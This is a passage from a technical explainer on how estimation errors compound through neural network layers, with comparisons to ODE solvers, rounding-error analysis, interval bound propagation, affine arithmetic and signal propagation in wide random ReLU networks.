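where T = Nh is the total time. The left-hand side is the same sum as in the 32-layer calculation, with g = 1 + hλ. For Euler's method, δ is at most a constant times h², so the whole bound is proportional to h. In the example, it gives at most 0.23 for h = 0.1, about twice the actual error. The gain per step is 1.1, as in the worst row of the table above, but shorter steps bring the gain closer to 1. Ten steps at gain 1.1 enlarge an error by a factor of 2.59 and twenty steps at 1.05 by a factor of 2.65, and no number of steps takes the factor beyond e.

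A well-known picture of this argument is called Lady Windermere's fan, after the play by Oscar Wilde. It shows the exact solution starting from each point the solver reaches, drawn up to the final time. The curves spread out like the ribs of a fan. At the final time, the gap between two neighbouring curves is one step's local error after the equation has enlarged or shrunk it, and the gaps add up to the global error.

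The same construction works for covariance propagation. It replaces the true distribution of the pre-activations at one layer with the Gaussian that the chain assumes there, then runs the rest of the network exactly and records the average output. Doing this at the first layer gives the true answer, because the pre-activations there are Gaussian. Doing it at the last hidden layer gives the chain's own estimate. The change from each layer to the next is one gap in the fan, and the gaps add up exactly to the total error, with no first-order approximation. Running the rest of the network exactly would in practice mean sampling, so this construction can diagnose a chain's errors but can't replace sampling.

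In general, a solver converges if it is stable and its local errors are small. Stability means that the gains, taken over the whole run, stay below a limit that does not depend on the number of steps. Wu and colleagues' main theorem has a similar form, with width in place of step size. At a fixed depth, the number of gains to multiply is fixed, so the final error shrinks as the network widens and the per-layer errors shrink. This argument does not limit the error as depth grows.

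### Rounding errors

Rounding errors are a second comparison, and random signs have been central to the argument about them. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where the size of δ is at most a small number u, called the unit roundoff. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, it is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004.

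A calculation with n operations in a row can pick up n rounding errors. In the worst case they all point the same way and compound as (1 + u)ⁿ, where u is the unit roundoff. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) starts from the traditional worst-case bounds, which contain the constant nu/(1 − nu). For a sum of 256 terms in bfloat16, nu equals 1 and the bound is infinite. Mary and Higham (2019) noted in a talk with the same title that actual errors are usually much smaller than such bounds.

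Their explanation is that rounding errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the factor n shrinks to roughly √n. *A Survey of Numerical Methods Utilizing Mixed Precision Arithmetic* (2020) gives a constant proportional to √(n log n), and the bound holds with a probability that does not fall as n grows. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) derives the √n dependence rigorously. For the bfloat16 sum, √n × u is 1/16, so the bound becomes informative again. In the 32-layer example, replacing n with √n reduces the result from 0.032 to 0.0057.

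The weak point is the assumption about the errors, which *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) describes as useful "if not always realistic". For instance, when a computer adds up many positive numbers, the running total grows while the numbers being added do not. Just above 256, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it back to 256. A sum of a thousand ones therefore stops at 256. Connolly (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding*, calls this stagnation. Each rounding error after that point is −1, so the errors add up without cancelling.

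Experiments in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) show the same limit. For long vectors of non-negative numbers, the paper's probabilistic expression stops being an upper bound on the actual error. For data with a mean at or near zero, by contrast, Higham and Mary's *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels* proves bounds much smaller than √n × u. Whether rounding errors cancel therefore depends on the numbers in the calculation as well as on the rounding rule.

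Changing the rounding rule can also make the assumption true. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, so that the average result is exact. For example, it would turn 257 into 256 or 258 with equal probability. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the resulting errors have mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. This is slightly weaker than independence, but enough for the √n bounds to hold without further assumptions about the errors.

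### Rounding errors in neural networks

When a computer runs a neural network, rounding errors pass from layer to layer as closure errors do. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) bounds the error of a single operation by two terms. The first is the rounding error of the input multiplied by the operation's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the operation can stretch the distance between two inputs. The second is the new rounding error of the result.

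El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) derive the recursion for a whole MLP in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, using relative errors. Their gain is a condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify a relative error in its inputs. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes how condition numbers separate a problem's sensitivity from the quality of the method used to solve it, much as the recursion here separates Gₗ from dₗ.

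For a small error, the condition number of a ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the magnification comes from the weighted sums. For the sum of w₁h₁, w₂h₂ and so on, the condition number is

(|w₁h₁| + |w₂h₂| + …)/|w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …|.

If a neuron adds 1.00 and −0.99, the condition number of the sum is 1.99/0.01 = 199, so errors of 0.1 per cent in the two terms can change the result by about 20 per cent. When El arar and colleagues unroll their recursion, the condition numbers of all later layers multiply each layer's error, as in the three-term sum above.

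El arar and colleagues use this to decide which sums need more precision. Their algorithm computes a layer in low precision, estimates each neuron's condition number from the result, and recomputes only the neurons with large condition numbers in higher precision. On MLPs with three to eight layers, trained to classify small images, it often gave a better balance between accuracy and computation than using one precision throughout. But the algorithm ignores the product of later condition numbers, which they explain is hard to compute and reflects only the worst neuron in each layer.

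*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer's blocks add their outputs to a running total. In the paper's analysis, this total can grow with depth, which makes each new block less sensitive to errors already in the total. Block m multiplies the inherited error by at most 1 + χ/mᵛ. Here χ depends on the weights, and v, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on how fast the total grows. If v = 0, the error bound grows exponentially with depth. If v = ½, it grows more slowly than any exponential, and if v = 1, it grows as a power of the depth.

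The total error is far smaller when the gain falls towards 1 than when it stays constant. With χ = 1 and a new error of 0.001 in each of 32 blocks, a constant gain of 2 gives a total of about 4 million, while a gain of 1 + 1/m, which also starts at 2, gives about 0.10.

Budzinskiy and colleagues also measured the rounding error in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, by comparing its usual 32-bit calculation with a 64-bit one on 100 passages of text. Their analysis had predicted that the error would grow as a power of the depth, which is slower than exponential growth. With random weights, the error did grow more slowly than exponentially, and more slowly than the bound, but with trained weights it grew exponentially, though at a slow rate. They suggest that this is because the sizes of trained weights vary from block to block, while their theorem assumes identical blocks.

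### Where the comparisons fail

When estimates are chained through a network's layers, their errors follow the same recursion as errors in solvers and rounding, but the chain lacks some of the properties that make errors manageable in those two cases.

A solver can take shorter steps, which makes the local errors smaller and moves the gain towards 1. Running it again with half the step also gives an estimate of the remaining error. A network's layers are fixed, so one cannot replace a layer of gain 1.1 with two layers of gain 1.05 without changing the network. Doubling the number of layers with gain 1.1 squares the total amplification, whereas halving a solver's step leaves it about the same. Residual networks, in which each layer makes a small change to its input, are closer to a solver. One can adjust K, but in the basic version of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, each extra order multiplies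 the computation by roughly the width.

In a differential equation of the kind above, the current value of y determines all later values, but a layer's mean and covariance do not determine those of the next layer. A chain that carries only these statistics therefore has no exact rule for Cₗ to approximate, and some per-layer error is unavoidable.

Rounding errors often behave as if they were random, and stochastic rounding can guarantee the property that the √n bounds depend on. Closure errors have no such guarantee. Some always have the same sign, such as the variance lost by cutting the covariance series short.

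However, errors that share a sign within each layer do not necessarily add up at the output, because the weights can change their signs. Suppose the estimated mean of every neuron in a layer is too high by 0.001. The error in each pre-activation of the next layer is then 0.001 times the sum of its incoming weights. With independent random weights of variance 2/n, this sum is as likely to be negative as positive and its typical size is √2, so the errors are about 0.0014 in size with random signs. Random weights therefore randomize the signs of a systematic error in the means, but they preserve the sign of one in the variances, because the next layer multiplies variances by squared weights, which are never negative. If the weights all shared a sign, the errors in the means would continue to share one too.

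### Why multiplying layer norms gives too large a bound

We can also bound the growth of errors without following them through the network. Each layer can multiply an inherited error by at most its Lipschitz constant, so the product of the constants of successive layers limits the growth of any error passing through them. For a matrix, the constant is its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and for a ReLU it is 1. The same reasoning applies to a chain if we use the Lipschitz constants of the calculations Cₗ.

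The limit is usually far too high because the error reaches it only if every layer stretches the error as much as it can. That happens only if the error leaves each layer pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but the two layers together leave the error unchanged, so the true factor is 1. After 32 of these alternating layers, the product of the norms is about 4 billion and the true factor is still 1.

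Random weights produce the same problem. A wide square matrix of independent weights with variance 2/n has a norm of about 2.8, so the product of the norms over 32 layers is about 3 × 10¹⁴. But a small change to a typical input keeps roughly its original size as it passes through such a ReLU network. Each layer's matrix stretches some directions by about 2.8, but there is no reason to expect an error from earlier layers to point mainly in one of them.

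Bounds based on condition numbers have a similar problem. If a neuron adds 256 equal activations with random Gaussian weights, the sum of the absolute terms is typically about 13 times the size of the sum itself. Relative errors in the activations can therefore grow 13-fold, but only if their signs match those of all 256 weights. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the sum is typically about the same size as theirs.

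The χ in Budzinskiy and colleagues' bound depends on products of weight norms. They computed these products for GPT-2 XL and found that χ was much greater than 1, so the bound grows extremely fast regardless of how the running total behaves. They call this worst-case bound "practically vacuous". The norm products were about 30 to 100 times as large in the trained model as in the randomly initialised one.

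*Deterministic and probabilistic backward error analysis of neural networks* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2024) gives both worst-case bounds for rounding errors and probabilistic bounds that are sharper on average. A probabilistic bound can be much smaller, but it fails if the errors line up in a way that its assumptions exclude. Which bound to use depends on the purpose, since a worst-case bound holds for every error of the permitted size, including one chosen by an adversary.

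A middle course for a chain is to multiply the gain matrices themselves instead of their norms. This keeps track of directions, so it gives the correct factor of 1 in the example with alternating doubling and halving. For covariance propagation at width 256, a full gain matrix would have billions of entries, but we can find how one output responds to an error in any earlier layer without constructing the matrix. We work backwards through the chain, as training does to calculate gradients, which takes about as much computation as running the chain once. The result is only a first-order approximation, whereas a Lipschitz bound holds for errors of any size. The gains can be calculated from the weights and the estimated statistics, but the total error also depends on the error each layer introduces, and finding that requires the true statistics, which the chain was built to estimate.

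## Why interval bounds blow up with depth

A chain that carries guaranteed bounds avoids this problem. For each quantity, it carries a lower and an upper limit that the true value must lie between, instead of a single estimate. The width of the final range then limits the error, even if the true statistics are unknown. The simplest such method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which researchers mainly use to prove that no small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. But in normally trained networks, the bounds widen so quickly with depth that they soon become useless.

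### The interval rule for a layer

Suppose each input to a layer lies within a distance r of a centre c. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the rule for passing these intervals through the layer. With weights W and biases b, the pre-activations have

centres Wc + b and radii |W|r,

where c and r are now vectors and |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The signs make no difference to the radius. If an input can move by 0.1 in either direction and its weight is −2, the weighted sum can move by 0.2 in either direction. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new one.

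For a single layer these intervals are as narrow as possible, since each end of a neuron's interval is a value the neuron takes on some permitted input. But the inputs that produce these extreme values usually differ between neurons, and the intervals do not include that information. The next layer's bounds therefore allow for every neuron taking its worst value at the same time, even if no single input can cause that.

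To certify a classifier, one computes an upper limit on each wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If every limit is below zero, no input in the starting box changes the answer. The whole calculation takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

### The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

Interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same quantity as if they could take different values, which is called the dependency problem. If X lies between 1 and 3, then X − X is zero, but the interval rule gives [1 − 3, 3 − 1] = [−2, 2]. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, note that the problem arises whether one stores an interval as two endpoints or as a centre and a radius.

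The same thing happens in the two-neuron network from earlier, where z₁ = ReLU(x), z₂ = ReLU(−x), u₁ = z₁ − z₂ = x and u₂ = z₁ + z₂ = |x|. If x lies in [−1, 1], both activations lie in [0, 1]. The interval rule gives [−1, 1] for u₁, which is exact. For u₂ it gives [0, 2], twice as wide as the true range of [0, 1], because it allows z₁ and z₂ to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

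The wrapping effect arises because intervals for two quantities describe an upright rectangle and cannot describe a tilted one. In Rump and Kashiwagi's example, a square is rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original square. After eight steps the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, even though eight 45-degree turns return the original square to its starting position.

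The name "wrapping effect" comes from attempts to solve differential equations with interval arithmetic. According to *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, the rotated boxes in those calculations could grow exponentially. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, point out that shorter time steps make this growth worse, even though they make Euler's method more accurate. Rotating the box through a full circle in 16 steps instead of eight makes it grow 72-fold, and using 32 steps makes it grow about 180-fold. As the steps get shorter, the growth factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

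### A random ReLU layer

Each layer of a random network mixes its inputs in hundreds of dimensions at once, so boxes grow much faster. Take a layer of width n = 256 with independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, and suppose that every input has an interval of radius r. The average absolute value of a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), so the average radius of a pre-activation is

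n × √(2/n) × √(2/π) × r = 2√(n/π) r ≈ 18r.

The ReLU then halves the average radius. If the intervals are wide compared with their centres, each runs from about −18r to 18r, and the ReLU turns it into roughly [0, 18r], which has radius 9r. If the intervals are narrow, the ReLU leaves about half of them unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the average radius is again 9r. The same holds for widths in between, because random weights make the centres c and −c equally likely, and the radii after the ReLU in those two cases always add up to the radius before it.

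The intervals therefore grow about 9-fold per layer, or by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁰ over 32 layers. To guarantee the last layer's activations to within 1, we would have to know the inputs to within about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

A typical real perturbation, by contrast, keeps roughly its original size. If each input moves by r in a random direction, each pre-activation moves by only about 1.4r, and the ReLU then shrinks the movement again. Only a small part of the gap arises because an interval has to cover the worst input instead of a typical one. An input can move one first-layer neuron by the full 18r if each of its components moves in the direction that matches the sign of that neuron's weight, but the same input typically moves any other neuron in the layer by only 1.4r. The second layer's bounds nevertheless allow for all 256 neurons being at the ends of their intervals together. For a very small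 perturbation in a wide network, the true worst case for a single pre-activation remains about 18r even in deep layers.

Interval bounds are much looser here than the product of matrix norms. The corners of a box of radius r around 256 inputs are 16r from its centre. Multiplying 16r by the 32 matrix norms, each about 2.8, limits any activation's movement to about 5 × 10¹⁵ times r. That limit is still too large to be useful, but it is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the interval bound.

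### Tightness in wide and deep networks

Krukowski and colleagues prove that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth in a network of random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. With layers of width n, the smallest box around the true outputs is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box, however many layers there are. IBP multiplies the box's width by that factor at every layer. For n = 256 the factor is 12.8, so after two layers the IBP box is 163 times as wide as the input box, when 12.8 times would be enough. The proof covers only linear layers, with no ReLU.

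Mao and colleagues measure the loss by tightness, which they define as the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the radius that IBP gives. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means its bounds are far too wide.

For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the exact radii are |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. An input can affect an output along many paths, one through each hidden neuron. The exact formula adds the effects of these paths before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which rules out cancellation.

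Mao and colleagues prove that with random Gaussian weights, the expected tightness of this two-matrix network is about √(π/2n), or 0.056 at width 500. Tightness falls polynomially with width but exponentially with depth, because each extra layer loses more of the cancellation. Initialising with smaller weights does not help, because it shrinks the exact box and the IBP box by the same factor.

They also extend the two-layer result to ReLU networks with very small input boxes, where the expected tightness is √2 times higher, or about √(π/n). At width 256 this is 0.11, or about 1/9, which agrees with the 9-fold growth calculated above. In a simulation of a two-layer network, the ReLU tightness was 1.417 times the linear one, close to the predicted √2 ≈ 1.414. In experiments with larger convolutional networks at initialisation, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with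 depth.

### Training a network to suit its bounds

Training can make interval bounds much tighter. IBP training calculates the loss from the worst outputs that the interval bounds allow, so it favours weights that keep the bounds narrow. Mao and colleagues used it to train a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The tightness of the bounds rose to 0.98 as they increased the perturbations used in training. Adversarial training, which uses altered images found by an attack on the network, barely changed the tightness.

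For a linear network, interval bounds are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have effects of the same sign. Non-negative weights guarantee this, but they severely limit what the network can compute. Other sign patterns also work but leave little freedom. If two 256 × 256 weight matrices have no zero entries and their product has this property, then in each matrix the signs of one row and one column determine all the others, so only 511 of the matrix's 65,536 signs are free.

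The drawback is lower accuracy. The table below gives Mao and colleagues' comparison for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The verifier is more precise than IBP. Some of the accuracy figures come from earlier papers.

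| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.2% | 0.001 | not given |
| Adversarial training with a light IBP penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| IBP on small boxes inside the permitted region | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP on the whole region | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Full IBP training gave by far the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy of the three methods with a reported figure. A precise verifier could still certify many images despite loose interval bounds, but no verifier could certify images that the network misclassified. At larger perturbations (8/255), the methods with tighter bounds certified more images than the light penalty.

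Depth remained a problem even with IBP training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers and measured how many training images IBP could certify. The share rose up to seven layers and then fell. Making the networks wider gave steady but diminishing gains.

### What intervals cannot certify

For some tasks, no choice of weights lets IBP prove everything that is true. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, show this with three points on a line. The network's output must be negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2, and positive at every point less than 1 away from 0.

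The function 1 − |x| meets these requirements, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For inputs in [−r, r], the true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1. But the interval rule allows both ReLUs to equal r at once and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so it can certify the middle point only when r is below ½.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network, whatever its depth or shape, can be certified by intervals at every distance below 1 around all three points. Any network that meets the requirements must output 0 at −1 and 1, because its output changes sign there. They prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two such points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include 0, although the true output is positive throughout.

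The three-point theorem depends on requiring IBP to certify every distance up to the full limit. It does not stop IBP from certifying slightly smaller distances. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work by Baader, Mirman and Vechev showing that ReLU networks suited to interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit that holds even with a gap between the regions. They place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require the network to output the right sign within a distance α of each point. IBP cannot certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up), which is nine or more when α = 0.5. Such a network can still classify any number of these points robustly, so the limitation comes from IBP.

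### Methods that keep track of dependencies

Affine arithmetic retains some of the relationships that intervals discard. It writes each quantity as

c + γ₁ε₁ + γ₂ε₂ + …,

where the symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on can each take any value in [−1, 1], and different quantities can share them. If X = 2 + ε₁, then X − X is exactly zero because the two multiples of ε₁ cancel. Taken together, the possible values of several such quantities form a zonotope, a shape like a box but with more faces, which need not be upright. Weighted sums turn one zonotope exactly into another, so linear layers cause no wrapping.

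A ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative still causes an error. Affine arithmetic approximates it by a straight line and adds a new symbol to cover the difference. On [−1, 1], for example, the line x/2 + ¼ is never more than ¼ away from ReLU(x). For the two-neuron network with x = ε₁, this gives

z₁ = ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂ and z₂ = ¼ − ½ε₁ + ¼ε₃.

The multiples of ε₁ cancel in the sum u₂, leaving the exact range, [0, 1]. But u₁ = ε₁ + ¼ε₂ − ¼ε₃ has the range [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the interval result. Rump and Kashiwagi give a similar example, where squaring a number between 1 and 3 produces the affine range [−1, 9] instead of [1, 9]. To avoid this, they also compute ordinary intervals and use the overlap, so the result is never wider than the one from interval arithmetic.

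Linear relaxation uses two lines for each uncertain ReLU. If the pre-activation y lies in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive, then

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Starting at the output, one substitutes these inequalities back through the layers, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each coefficient. This produces a bound that is a linear function of the network's inputs, and its largest value over a box is easy to calculate. In the two-neuron network, u₂ is at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, because x cancels.

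| Method | Range of u₁ | Range of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| Affine arithmetic | [−1.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] |
| Linear relaxation with α = 0 | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

These methods need much more computation than IBP. In affine arithmetic, each uncertain ReLU adds a symbol to the calculations for every later layer. If all the ReLUs in a network of width 256 were uncertain, each neuron would depend on about 8,000 symbols by the 32nd layer. In linear relaxation, finding l and u for every neuron means substituting back from every layer. At this width and depth, a straightforward implementation takes about 2,000 times as many multiplications as IBP.

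One can also carry quadratic and higher terms, as Neumaier (2002) explains in *Taylor forms*. With 256 inputs, a full quadratic expression has about 33,000 coefficients for each neuron, and a cubic one has about 2.9 million. The number of coefficients grows much as it does for higher cumulants. Neumaier warns that over wide boxes these expressions can give worse bounds than plain interval arithmetic.

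Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP with affine arithmetic and with doubleton arithmetic, another method that handles linear layers exactly. They tested image classifiers on inputs near the boundary between two classes and measured the range each method gave for the output probabilities. IBP often gave the full range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative for a probability. The other two methods gave much narrower ranges that were nearly identical to each other. Doubleton arithmetic was too slow for the larger networks because its running time grows as the cube of the layer width, while affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster.

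In many of these tests, the affine ranges were close to the range covered by 1,000 random inputs from the same box. Random inputs are unlikely to include the worst cases, so this comparison cannot show how close the affine ranges were to the exact range.

Keeping dependencies helps most when few ReLUs are uncertain. Mao and colleagues put the proportion at about 1 per cent for the networks and perturbations that researchers usually study. In a random network with wide input boxes, almost every ReLU is uncertain, and affine bounds still grow exponentially with depth. If each pre-activation can range over about [−r, r], the best line misses the ReLU by up to r/4. Each neuron's error has its own symbol, so the next layer multiplies each error by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. At width 256 these absolute values sum to 18, so the errors contribute 18 × r/4 = 4.5r to each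 new radius. The affine ranges therefore grow at least 4.5-fold per layer, compared with 9-fold for intervals.

More precise verifiers avoid this error by splitting an uncertain ReLU into two cases, active and inactive, and bounding each separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, but the number of cases can double with each neuron they split. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

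Progress on the standard tests was slow in the early 2020s. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60.5 per cent, while ordinary classifiers were more than 95 per cent accurate. Two years later, Mao and colleagues reached 63.3 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 with a wider network. For changes of up to 8/255, they reached 35.0 per cent.

### Guaranteed and heuristic estimates

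Interval bounds and mean propagation both discard the relationships between neurons. Interval bounds allow all the uncertainties to push a sum in the same direction, while mean propagation treats them as independent. In the random layer above, the interval bound is 18r and the independent estimate is about 1.4r. Most of the effects in a wide random network cancel, so the independent estimate is usually much closer to the truth.

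Intervals do better when the neurons vary together, as in Kuang and Lin's average of identical copies, where the independence assumption failed badly. If the copied value lies in [−1, 1], so does the average, and the interval rule gives exactly that range. Interval bounds can only err by being too wide, whereas a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

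This guarantee could be valuable for the rare catastrophes that concern ARC. If the upper bound on a dangerous output is below the level that causes harm, no input in the box, however unusual, can push the output to that level. A heuristic estimate of the probability doesn't guarantee this.

Such a proof would be very hard to obtain for the random networks in Wu and colleagues' task. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so one would have to choose a box and account separately for the inputs outside it. With 256 input coordinates, the box must extend about seven standard deviations in each direction to leave out less than one input in a billion. The first layer's pre-activations would then have intervals of about ±126, although their standard deviation is 1.4, and each later layer would widen the intervals 9-fold.

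The true average must also lie between the interval limits, so IBP can in principle check a heuristic estimate of it. After a few layers, though, the limits are so far apart that almost any estimate would fall between them.

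## How the error grows with depth in wide random networks

How a chain's error grows with depth depends on how much a typical layer enlarges or shrinks the error from earlier layers, and how much new error it adds. We can calculate the first quite accurately in a wide random network, because a sum over hundreds of independent weights is usually close to its average.

### Ordered, chaotic and critical networks

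The calculation uses results about two different inputs passed through the same random network. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, analyse this in the limit of infinite width, following Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017). They track the correlation c between the pre-activations that the two inputs produce in each layer. If c is near 1, the layer responds to both inputs in almost the same way.

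If the weights have variance w/n, a layer multiplies the mean square of a small difference between two inputs by

χ = w × (average squared slope of the activation function).

When χ is below 1, the network is ordered. Differences between inputs shrink exponentially with depth, so a deep network gives almost the same output for every input. When χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and two nearly identical inputs can produce very different outputs. In chaotic networks with tanh activations, Schoenholz and colleagues observed that c settles at a value below 1, however similar the inputs were. At χ = 1, the network is critical, and small differences neither grow nor shrink exponentially.

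A ReLU has slope 1 on the half of its inputs that are positive and slope 0 on the rest, so χ = w/2 and the critical value is w = 2. This is He initialisation, which also keeps the average square of the activations constant from layer to layer. With w = 1.8, the average square falls to 3 per cent of its original value over 32 layers, and with w = 2.2 it grows 21-fold.

For a ReLU network without biases, w doesn't affect a chain's variance-normalised error. Multiplying every weight by the same constant scales the outputs, their standard deviation and the chain's estimates by the same factor. The results below for w = 2 therefore hold for any other value.

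### The gain on an error in the mean

Suppose that a chain's estimates of the mean activations in one layer have errors e₁, …, eₙ. The resulting error in a pre-activation of the next layer is a weighted sum of these errors. The new weights are independent of the errors, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, so the mean square of the sum is twice the average of the squared errors. The ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by Φ(μ/σ), the probability that the neuron is active. The layer therefore multiplies the mean squared error by

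2 × (average of Φ(μ/σ)² over the neurons).

In the first hidden layer every μ is zero, so Φ(μ/σ) = ½ and the mean-squared gain is 2 × ¼ = ½. In a deep layer, most means are large compared with the spread around them, so about half the neurons are active on nearly every input and the other half on almost none. The average of Φ² is therefore close to ½, and the gain is close to 1. For a small difference between two inputs, χ = 1 in every layer because χ depends on the average of Φ instead of Φ².

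To find the gain in between, note that Φ(μ/σ)² is the probability that a neuron is active on both of two independent inputs. The average product of the neuron's pre-activations on those inputs is μ². So for two independent inputs, the correlation c is the share of the pre-activations' average square that comes from their means. For two Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and correlation c, the probability that both are positive is ½ − arccos(c)/2π, which makes the mean-squared gain

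1 − arccos(c)/π.

Two independent inputs start with a correlation near 0 in a wide network, and each ReLU layer changes it to

c_next = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the values below. The last column is the variance of the output over inputs for a network with that many hidden layers.

| Hidden layer | Correlation c | Mean-squared gain | Output variance |
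|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The gain on the means never exceeds 1. Early layers shrink an error substantially, while later ones pass it on almost unchanged. In a network with 32 hidden layers, a squared error that arises in layer 8 falls to about 6 per cent of its original size by the last hidden layer. A squared error from layer 16 falls to 21 per cent, and one from layer 24 falls to 51 per cent.

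In *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022) reached a closely related result while studying which layers adapt most to the training data. They compare the gradients of the output with respect to layer l for two different inputs. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with He initialisation, they prove that the average product of these gradients scales as (l/L)³ when l is much smaller than the depth L. The proof makes the standard assumption that the weights used to calculate gradients are independent of those used to run the network.

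To first order, when the mean of an activation changes, the average output changes in proportion to the gradient averaged over inputs. The square of that average equals the average product of the gradients for two independent inputs, so Lou and colleagues' result also describes the mean-squared gain from layer l to layer L. It agrees with the formula above, in which the gain of layer l approaches 1 − 3/l. However, the cubic law exaggerates the damping in networks of moderate depth, giving 1.6 per cent instead of 6 per cent for an error passing from layer 8 to layer 32.

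### Inputs become more alike

The damping doesn't improve a chain's score as much as these figures suggest, because the score divides the squared error by the output variance, which also falls with depth. Hayou and colleagues prove that in a critical ReLU network

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²)

for large l. Two inputs therefore become steadily more alike, though far more slowly than in an ordered network. This too is a limiting formula. At layer 32 it gives 0.043, while the exact recursion gives 0.027.

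The output variance is proportional to 1 − c, so it falls roughly as 1/L². In a network with one hidden layer, the average output has a standard deviation of 0.8 across draws of the weights, and a single run typically differs from that average by 1.2. With 32 hidden layers, these figures are 1.4 and 0.22. Most of a deep network's output is the same for every input, so estimating its average to the same absolute accuracy takes 27 times fewer sample runs with 32 hidden layers than with one.

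A single run of the network becomes more accurate with depth, so a chained estimate must also become more accurate to keep the same score. An estimator that always guesses zero, the average output over random weights, scores 0.47 with one hidden layer, which is better than a single run. With 32 hidden layers it scores 38, although its absolute error is less than twice as large.

The falling variance offsets much of the damping. The table below shows how much of an error in the means remains at layer 32, first as a share of the original squared error and then with the squared error at each layer divided by that layer's variance.

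| Layer where the error arises | Squared error remaining | Variance-normalised error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 25% |
| 8 | 6% | 36% |
| 16 | 21% | 58% |
| 24 | 51% | 79% |

At large depths, the squared error falls as (l/L)³ and the variance as (l/L)², so the normalised error falls only as l/L. If every layer added the same normalised error with random signs, the total would still grow in proportion to depth, at about half the rate without damping.

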